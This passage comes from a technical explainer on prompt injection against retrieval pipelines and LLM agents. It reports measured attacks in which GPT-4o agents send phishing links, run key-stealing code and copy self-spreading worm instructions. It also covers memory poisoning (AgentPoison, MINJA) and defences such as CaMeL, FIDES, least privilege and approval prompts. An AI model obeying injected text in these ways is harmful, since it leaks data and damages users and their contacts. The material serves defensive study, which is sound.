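| The agent gave the attacker's fixed answer | 2–16% | 0–4% |
| It sent phishing links to all contacts | 92–99% | 58–84% |
| It ran the hostile code | 2–4% | 18–26% |
| A team of agents ran the hostile code | 56–80% | 36–56% |

A phishing link leads to a fraudulent page, typically one that asks for a password. GPT-4o nearly always sent these links, which can't be undone, but almost never ran the code. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model avoided openly harmful text, such as a suspicious script, but carried out requests that looked like ordinary office work, such as emailing one's contacts. A single figure for how often a model follows injected instructions would hide this difference.

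The code was meant to steal the private keys that let a user log in to other computers. In the last test, one agent searched the mailbox, another ran code, and an "orchestrator" divided the work between them. GPT-4o's rate rose to 72% with the tuned prefix and 80% with the prefix and the question together. The researchers attribute this to the fact that the agent running the code never saw the hostile email or the employee's question. It received a script from another agent that it had no reason to distrust. When agents pass work along like this, the evidence that an outsider wrote it can disappear.

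Dividing the work could plausibly have caused the increase, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The team of agents used different software from the single agent, and the researchers also reworded the attack to suit it.

The retrieval-only and agent results are even harder to compare because they come from different models, document collections and questions. The agents also often rewrote a question before searching, which changes what the search finds. The figures therefore don't show that agents are safer, even though the retrieval-only systems gave the fixed answer about 65% of the time and the GPT-4o agent at most 16%. A fair test would use the same model, mailbox and planted email, with and without tools.

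GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and developers report much lower failure rates for their newest models. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often a current agent would fail, but better for judging what follows a failure, because the email and code tools would do the same things if a newer model made the same calls.

### Instructions that outlast the task

A single-shot pipeline normally keeps nothing from the outsider's email after it answers, and the model sees the email again only if another question retrieves it. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes from earlier tasks that they search when starting a new one. If the model obeys an instruction in the email to save a note, that note can affect later tasks even after the company has deleted the email.

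Suppose the outsider's email makes the assistant record that suppliers' invoices should go to a new address. If the assistant handles 10,000 tasks a month and the note appears in 1% of them, following the email once puts the outsider's text into 100 tasks a month. None of those tasks needs the original email, and the note looks like something the assistant learned from its own work.

The 2024 paper *AgentPoison* tested attacks on the memory or document store of three agents, one that drove a simulated car, one that answered factual questions and one that handled health records. The attacks added malicious examples to the store, and a trigger phrase in a later request, tuned for this purpose, caused the search to return them. The attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time on average, although fewer than 0.1% of the stored records were malicious. Performance on requests without the trigger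 fell by no more than 1%, so ordinary use would give little sign of the problem.

The attacker in that study had to be able to write to the store and get the trigger phrase into a request. Chang and colleagues object to tests that depend on such phrases, because those tests don't show whether a natural question would retrieve the planted text. MINJA, a 2025 attack by Dong and colleagues, doesn't require direct write access to the store. The attacker is an ordinary user who asks a series of questions that lead the agent to write the harmful records itself. This works only if the agent keeps one memory for several users, so that one person's session can affect another's.

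An instruction can also survive outside the agent's memory. In *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify attacks partly by how they persist, which can be in the current session, the search index, the agent's memory, its working files or a stolen access token. Starting a new session clears only the session. Cleaning up after an attack on a retrieval-only system mostly involves the corpus, saved answers and logs, but after an attack on an agent, someone also has to inspect everything the agent could write to.

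### Instructions that copy themselves

If an agent can send email, an attacker can also instruct it to copy the attacker's instructions into the emails it sends. The recipient's assistant stores the message, retrieves it for a later question, and may then copy the instructions into more emails. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated such a worm (a program or text that spreads by copying itself) in their 2024 paper *Here Comes The AI Worm*, using email assistants they had built for the test.

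The assistants didn't need much freedom. A program that follows fixed steps to retrieve old messages, draft a reply and send it automatically is enough, even though its model never chooses a tool, because text from one mailbox can get into another without anybody reading it.

Chang and colleagues doubt that the original worm would often have been retrieved. Its email had a harmless company description in front of the instructions so that it would match more questions, but when they tried this on their own mailbox, the search almost never returned it. When they put a tuned prefix and the question in front instead, the search always returned the email. GPT-4o then sent an email containing the instructions in 18% of runs, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 64%. With the prefix alone, the rates were 0% and 46%.

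Whether a worm spreads depends on how many new assistants each infected one infects. Write *m* for the number of messages it sends, *a* for the share of recipients with a similar assistant, *r* for the chance that the recipient's assistant retrieves the message, and *c* for the chance that it copies the instructions. The average number of new infections is

$$
\rho=m\,a\,r\,c
$$

The worm tends to grow if *ρ* is above 1 and die out if it is below. Suppose each infected assistant sends 50 messages, 40% of recipients have a similar assistant, and 30% of those assistants retrieve the message. With GPT-4o's copying rate of 18%, *ρ* is 1.08, so the worm would barely grow. With GPT-4o-mini's rate of 64%, *ρ* is 3.84, and after five rounds one infection would lead to more than 800 new ones. If the rate were 2%, *ρ* would be 0.12, and most outbreaks would end with the first victim. A modest improvement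 in the model can therefore greatly reduce spread, even if infection remains possible.

Those three inputs are invented, and nobody has measured them in a real company. Chang and colleagues counted a success when the outgoing email contained the instructions. They didn't follow the email to a second assistant, so the experiment covers only one step of the spread. Copies may also succeed less often than the original, because a prefix tuned to one employee's question may not match what the next employee asks.

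In a paper summarised by The Hacker News, Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and Nassi treat injected instructions as a kind of malware, which they call "promptware". They describe how a prompt can go through the usual stages of a cyberattack, such as gaining access, acquiring more privileges, persisting and moving to other systems. Most of those stages have no counterpart in a retrieval-only system, because the model has no privileges to extend and cannot reach another machine.

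### Harm through the reader

People also act on wrong answers, so a system without any tools can do serious harm. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing nonexistent court decisions from ChatGPT. In 2025, doctors reported that a man had spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning after he consulted ChatGPT about cutting salt out of his diet and replaced it with sodium bromide. Neither case involved a planted document, but an attacker could exploit some people's willingness to follow a chatbot without checking.

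For a retrieval-only system, the expected harm includes the chance that a person acts. Let *A* be the event that the model repeats a planted falsehood, *H* the event that a reader acts on it, and *L<sub>H</sub>* the resulting loss:

$$
\text{expected harm}=P(R)\times P(A\mid R)\times P(H\mid A)\times L_H
$$

Suppose nurses ask a clinic's assistant about drug doses, and somebody plants a page that lists one drug at ten times the correct dose. The search returns the page for 20 questions, and the model repeats the false dose in ten answers. The nurses recognise most of these answers as absurd but follow two, so two patients receive a dangerous dose even though the system can only display text. An agent whose only tool books meeting rooms could follow every hostile instruction it reads without causing comparable harm.

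A ranking of systems by risk should therefore consider the subject of their answers and the reader's ability to check them, as well as their tools. An employee who asks for the help desk's number usually doesn't know it, so she will dial a false one almost every time. Her presence in the process does little to protect the company against that attack.

The comparison is more useful when only the system's abilities change. If the clinic lets its assistant enter prescriptions directly, all ten wrong doses go into the records, including the eight that readers had caught, and the patients depend on a later check by a pharmacist or nurse. The new tool also allows harms that no misled nurse would cause, such as sending out patient records. An agent can also do harm faster. A person who believes a false answer makes one mistake at a time, while GPT-4o emailed every contact in a single run. But a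 retrieval-only system can also cause widespread harm if hundreds of people ask the same question before anyone corrects the page.

The two kinds of harm can also combine in one system. Suppose an agent pays the company's invoices, and the outsider plants a page that lists her own bank account number as a supplier's. When an employee asks the agent to pay that supplier, it retrieves the false account number and sends the money to the outsider. The agent followed only the employee's instructions, so a model that ignored every injected instruction would have made the same payment.

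## Limiting what injected text can make an agent do

Training and detectors make a model less likely to follow instructions in an outsider's email, but some emails will still work. A company that wants a firmer limit has to assume that the model will sometimes follow such instructions, and build the surrounding software so that little harm can result. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise treating the model as an untrusted code generator whose output other software must check before carrying it out. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a system in which the model proposes an action and the host program decides whether to perform it. The host program makes that decision with ordinary code, whose rules stay the same however persuasive the email is.

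### Least privilege for tools

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. Suppose the company wants the staff assistant to email answers to employees. A general email tool lets the model choose the text and the address, so a model that follows the outsider's instructions can send her the payroll. A narrower tool accepts only the text, and code fills in the address of the employee who logged in. The worst the model can do with this tool is send that employee a strange message.

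The same reasoning applies to credentials. An HR manager may open the payroll folder, but booking a meeting room doesn't require it. Write *G*<sub>user</sub> for what the employee may do and *G*<sub>task</sub> for what the task needs. The agent should get only the overlap:

$$
G=G_{\text{user}}\cap G_{\text{task}}
$$

The GitLost attack worked because an agent that replied to issues in one repository could also read private repositories. Code outside the model should hold the access tokens so that the model can't print them, and the tokens should expire when the task ends.

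The decision about what a task needs has to come before the agent reads any outside text, because otherwise that text can affect the decision. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) mentions a simple way to do this, in which the model commits to a set of tools at the start and the software disables the rest. This helps less when a task needs a dangerous combination of tools. For example, to answer a supplier's question about a contract, the assistant has to read the supplier's email, open a private file and send a reply.

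### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Answering the supplier involves all three parts of the lethal trifecta: untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advises people who assemble their own agents to avoid this combination entirely. He counts loading an image or offering a clickable link as a way to send data out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to actions that don't send data anywhere. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The table applies both rules to five versions of the staff assistant.

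| Version of the assistant | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads outside mail and payroll; displays plain text | Incomplete | Allows it | A planted email supplies a false phone number |
| Reads outside mail and payroll; can delete files but send nothing | Incomplete | Requires supervision | The assistant deletes the payroll files |
| Reads outside mail but nothing private; can post public notices | Incomplete | Allows it | It posts a false notice in the company's name |
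| Reads payroll and other files from trusted staff only; can email anyone | Incomplete | Allows it | An insider plants a command, or the model misreads a request |
| Reads outside mail and payroll; can email anyone | Complete | Requires supervision | It sends salaries to the outsider |

The second row shows the advantage of Meta's rule, since an attacker can do damage without stealing anything. The third row shows a weakness that Willison pointed out in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). Meta's diagram had labeled agents "safe" if they combined untrustworthy input with the power to change things, but that combination can cause harm even without private data.

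Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and doesn't claim that it is sufficient. It also classes misinformation in an answer as a less serious consequence that the rule doesn't address. That classification may be fair for an assistant that summarises emails, but not for one that a clinic's nurses use to look up drug doses, because a wrong answer could harm a patient.

Meta permits an agent to change its pair of properties during a session. For example, the assistant could search the web without access to private files, and then code could disable all outside communication and open the payroll folder. Communication then has to stay off, because the prompt may still contain a hostile web page. Starting a new session removes the page, unless the assistant has saved something from it in its memory.

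### Choosing the steps before reading the documents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that let an agent read untrusted text and still act. Their principle is that once an agent has read such text, the text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern gives up some flexibility.

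The strictest design is the action selector. The model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions, such as opening a support ticket, and never sees the result. Text planted in the result therefore can't affect the model, but the model also can't summarise a document.

Plan-then-execute allows more. The model writes a list of steps from the user's request alone, and software carries them out. For a request to send today's schedule to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a step or change the address, but it can change the body of the email, because the model writes that after reading the calendar.

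How well this works depends on how specific the plan is. If an assistant commits only to using a search command and a move command, a planted instruction can still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. The plan therefore needs to fix as many details of each step as possible. This is difficult for some requests, such as sorting a folder into categories that depend on the files' contents.

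The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model that has no tools and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no. If the task is to collect this month's invoices, text injected into one file can cause that file to be wrongly included but can't change how the system treats the others. RobustRAG also generates a separate answer from each retrieved passage, but the result of map-reduce can be an action.

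The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, generalizes the same separation. A privileged model plans and requests tool calls but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. For example, when the quarantined model drafts a reply to a supplier, ordinary code stores the draft and gives the privileged model only a name for it, such as DRAFT. The privileged model requests a tool call to send DRAFT, and the code inserts the text when it sends the message. A command in the supplier's email can affect the quarantined model's output, but it never reaches the privileged model.

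The pattern protects the choice of actions but not the data that passes through them, so the attacker can still control the draft. If the quarantined model also received private notes to help it write the reply, the supplier's email could make it include those notes, perhaps encoded in invisible characters.

The other two patterns address narrower problems. Code-then-execute replaces the list of steps with a program, which can include loops and conditions. Context minimisation deletes the user's words before the model writes its answer. For example, a car dealer's chatbot can turn a customer's message into a database query and then discard the message, so that a demand for a huge discount can't affect the quote.

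### CaMeL and one request to email a report

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which combines a program written in advance with a quarantined reader and adds checks on the data. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, having seen little progress towards a robust solution in the previous two and a half years.

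Suppose an HR manager asks the assistant to email the payroll report to the reviewer named in the audit notes. The notes are on the shared drive, and an employee has pasted in a paragraph from the outsider that gives her own address as the reviewer's. The privileged model sees only the manager's request and writes a program along these lines:

```
report  = find_file("payroll report")
notes   = find_file("audit notes")
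address = reader("the reviewer's email address", notes)
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. In the third line, the quarantined model reads the notes and returns the outsider's address. If the notes also contained a command to delete the report, nothing would happen, because the program has no line that deletes files and the quarantined model has no tools.

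CaMeL's interpreter attaches labels to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, the labels record where a value came from and who may read it.

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| report | Payroll folder | HR and finance |
| notes | Shared drive, including outside text | All staff |
| address | The notes, through the quarantined model | All staff |

When the program makes a new value *z* from *x* and *y*, the labels combine. In set notation,

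$$
\text{sources}(z)=\text{sources}(x)\cup\text{sources}(y)
\qquad
\text{readers}(z)=\text{readers}(x)\cap\text{readers}(y)
$$

A summary of the report and the notes would therefore have both files as sources, and only HR and finance could read it.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". A sensible policy for email is that everyone who receives the data must already have the right to read it:

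$$
\text{recipients}\subseteq\text{readers}(\text{report})
$$

The outsider isn't in HR or finance, so the interpreter blocks the call and the report stays in the company, even though the quarantined model treated the false paragraph as true.

If the paragraph had named somebody in finance, the policy would have allowed the email, and the report would have gone to the wrong person, though one allowed to read it. A stricter policy could require the address to come from a trusted source, but it would block every address found in the notes, including the correct one. Even the looser policy blocks a legitimate email if the real reviewer works for an outside accounting firm and nobody has added her to the report's readers.

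The protection also depends on correct labels and a trustworthy request. If someone has marked the payroll folder as open to everyone, the policy will let the report go anywhere. In an attack such as SearchLeak, the command arrives as the user's own query, so it would affect the plan itself.

### What CaMeL achieved on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such designs on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes it, the agent works in a simulated office, bank, travel agency or team chat. The testers put hostile text where an outsider's text would normally appear, such as in the body of an email. Code then checks the result, such as whether money moved, so the score doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

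*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun in which CaMeL blocked every attack with policy checks on, but completed far fewer tasks. Some attacks succeeded when the checks were off.

Two of those successes involved a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction and called the matching tool, so the text in the file could again determine the agent's actions, as it can in an ordinary agent. A plan written in advance therefore isn't enough unless something also checks each call.

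CaMeL's original evaluation recorded two successful attacks against the full system. One was a false alarm: the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the quoted text as a success for the attacker. The other was a payment that the user had told the agent to make according to a document, a case CaMeL's designers consider outside the problem they set out to solve. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that several independent systems fail on the same few cases, and interprets this as a limit of tracking data flows rather than a fault in one design.

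The evidence on lost usefulness is less consistent. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) cite the CaMeL and FIDES papers as showing that such defences reduce the number of completed tasks by up to 30%. They also consider the usual comparison unfair, because the benchmark counts a task as failed when a policy refuses a call, whereas a company could ask the employee for permission. The undefended agent can also act without asking anybody, which few companies would allow for serious actions.

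CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026), which includes another rerun of CaMeL, attributes the delay to writing the program, running it in a restricted interpreter, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model. The policy checks probably add little delay. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) found that policies people write in advance add very little time and almost no tokens.

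### FIDES and the designs that followed

In some tasks, the steps depend on what the agent finds. If an employee asks the assistant to complete today's to-do list, it can't plan every step before reading the list. In CaMeL, the plan can't depend on what the tools return. FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the planning model read the list but restricts what the model can do afterwards.

Information-flow control means labelling data and using the labels to decide where the data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that labels the planning model's whole prompt as well as individual values. The prompt starts as trusted. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text under a name, as in the dual-model pattern, and the prompt stays trusted. If the model reads the text, the prompt becomes untrusted, and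 the policy blocks consequential actions such as sending email.

FIDES can also query a quarantined model and restrict its output to a few possible answers. A choice among *n* answers carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, so a yes or no carries at most one. That is too little to contain a command or a salary, and a policy may allow a trusted action to use it. But injected text can still make the answer false, and a false answer can be enough for an attacker if the question is whether the finance director has approved a payment.

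Costa and colleagues found that FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark when they enforced suitable policies. Without policy checks, practical attacks worked against every design they tested, including FIDES. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a simple labelled agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, a model that reasons before it answers. The guarantee covers data that the agent sends directly, but not what others can infer from its actions. For example, if the agent emails one department when a salary is above a threshold and another when it is below, someone who sees only which department got an email learns something about the salary.

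Several 2026 designs build on these two. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model writes a plan with branches for what might appear, and a quarantined model processes the screenshots. A hostile page could still influence which branch runs, but it couldn't add a new one.

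AgentDojo may overstate how well all of these designs would work in an ordinary office. Its creators acknowledged that they had used relatively simple attacks. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that puts more emphasis on tasks that require replanning and on helpful instructions from third parties. The IT handbook consists largely of such instructions, so a design that ignores every instruction in a document can't follow the handbook.

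### Asking a person

When the code can't show that an action is safe, the agent can ask the employee to approve it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Suppose an employee sees 200 requests a month, one of them hostile, and has a 50% chance of catching the hostile one because she has stopped reading carefully. If the company cuts the number to 20, still including the hostile one, and her improved attention raises her chance of catching it to 90%, the chance of a harmful approval falls from 50% to 10%.

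Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure how many approvals a design needs. For *n* tasks, let *v<sub>i</sub>* be the number of actions in task *i* that the policy can't clear. The share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals each is

$$
\text{TCR@}k=\frac{1}{n}\Big|\big\{i:\ \text{task } i \text{ is complete and } v_i\le k\big\}\Big|
$$

The table gives their AgentDojo results with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. The last column shows the total number of approvals across all completed tasks.

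| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| The same agent with labels and policies | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

Prudentia is an extension of FIDES by many of the same researchers. It shows the planning model the policies, so the model can avoid steps that would need approval. It can also ask the employee to endorse a document instead of approving each action. If an email contains ten things to do, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. That saves effort, but the agent then treats the whole email as trusted, so an employee who overlooks one bad item has approved it along with the rest.

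These experiments don't measure fatigue. Kolluri and colleagues ran the tasks without attacks and assumed a person would approve legitimate actions and stop hostile ones. They did run attacks using WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. Prudentia blocked all of them without asking for approval, while between 15% and 61% succeeded against the ordinary agent, depending on the model and website. But the two legitimate tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, don't require the agent to understand untrusted text.

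The request should also include the facts the HR manager needs to check. "Send the report to the reviewer?" omits that the attachment is the payroll report, that the address is outside the company and that the address came from a paragraph an outsider wrote. Code should write this message from the labels, because a model that has read the outsider's text could leave out the warning. Code should also reveal or remove invisible characters, which even a careful reader would miss.

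Some products now ask people for approval less often. According to Willison's posts tagged "lethal-trifecta", in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans for Claude Code, its coding agent. The program that blocks actions in auto mode isn't affected by fatigue, but it can make the same mistake for every customer, so a company that relies on it still needs to limit the damage one wrong decision can do.

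### Sandboxes, spending limits and undo

A sandbox limits which files, programs and networks an agent's code can reach. The security company Sophos describes how OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, can put each session's tool calls in a separate container. The user has to switch this on, and OpenClaw's documentation warns that it isn't a perfect security boundary. ChatMate showed that an attacker may be able to escape from a sandbox.

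Even a perfect sandbox doesn't prevent harmful uses of the actions it permits. If the staff assistant may send email from inside one, it can email the payroll to the outsider without escaping. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) therefore recommends combining system-level restrictions with CaMeL's checks on where data came from. It also suggests replacing CaMeL's restricted Python with a simpler language designed for security, because some Python features make it hard to prove where information can flow.

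A spending limit restricts the damage from an attack even if nobody detects it. If the assistant can pay at most $500 a day and the finance team checks the account every seven days, the company can lose at most $3,500 between checks, however many hostile instructions the assistant obeys. The limit has to apply to the daily total, since an attacker could split a large payment into small ones. Similar limits can cover outside emails or file deletions, but a single email may be enough to leak the payroll.

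The company can also delay actions or make them reversible. The assistant could save emails as drafts, hold outgoing messages for ten minutes and move deleted files to a folder from which staff can restore them. These measures help only if somebody notices the problem in time. Jin and colleagues' system records each tool call and permission decision so that an investigator can reconstruct what happened, although a record cannot recover data that the outsider has already read.

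### How the protections differ between pipelines and agents

These controls limit actions, whereas a retrieval-only pipeline mainly needs protection for its answers and documents.

| | Single-shot, retrieval-only pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | Correct answers and private documents | The same, plus whatever the tools can send, change or spend |
| Typical failure | A false answer, a refusal, or private text in front of the wrong reader | An action nobody requested, or a requested action with a false detail |
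| Main control | Rules about what enters the corpus and who may search it | Narrow tools and a policy check before each call |
| Useful test | Plant harmless false facts, log in as different users and check the answers | Plant test instructions and false details, then check mail, files and accounts |

An agent that passes a test of its answers can still fail a test of its actions, because it can give an accurate summary after sending the payroll to a stranger. Individual controls also differ in how much protection they add.

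| Control | In the pipeline | In the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Search only what the user may read | Essential | Essential, for every search |
| Record sources and compare documents | Main defence against false answers | Also keeps false details out of actions |
| Train the model and add detectors | Fewer obeyed commands | The same, but each remaining failure can cost more |
| Block outside images and links | Closes the usual way out | Closes one way out of several |
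| Fix the steps and separate the reader | Already part of the design | Stops documents from choosing the actions |
| Label data and check each call | Little to check | Blocks forbidden transfers and payments |
| Ask a person | The reader sees the answer but may not know it is wrong | Can stop an action if requests are rare and clear |
| Limit spending and allow undo | Applies mainly to the number of questions | Reduces the largest possible loss |

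A single-shot pipeline already has much of the protection that the agent designs are meant to restore. Its steps are fixed, and the model that reads untrusted text, like CaMeL's quarantined model, has no tools. Putting the staff assistant inside CaMeL would therefore add delay but prevent few additional attacks, as long as the assistant's display doesn't contact outside servers.

CaMeL also wouldn't correct the help-desk number. The outsider's email supplies a false number, the quarantined model copies it accurately, and the interpreter labels it as coming from outside mail. The label could help if the company displayed it as a warning. But the policies in FIDES depend on labels, so two values *v* and *v′* with the same label get the same decision for a tool *f*:

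$$
\ell(v)=\ell(v')\;\Rightarrow\;\text{decision}(f,v)=\text{decision}(f,v')
$$

If two pages in the IT handbook give different numbers and both pages have the same label, these policies can't distinguish the right number from the wrong one. A CaMeL policy can also inspect the value itself, but it would need the right number for comparison to reject the wrong one.

An agent therefore needs the same protection for its corpus as a pipeline does. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the indexing software and private document stores among the components whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system. In the case of the agent that pays invoices, a policy that accepts account numbers only from trusted sources relies on the "outside" label on the outsider's page to refuse payment to her account.

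Suppose an employee saved the outsider's page to the shared drive and the ingestion program recorded the employee as its author. The page now has a trusted label and the plan contains exactly the payment the employee requested, so the policy allows it. The company has to prevent this earlier, by recording the page's original source with the copy and accepting supplier accounts only from a file that few people can edit. Correct labels alone would still let the outsider delay the payment, because until somebody removed her page from the index, the policy would refuse the payment whenever her page ranked above the real one.
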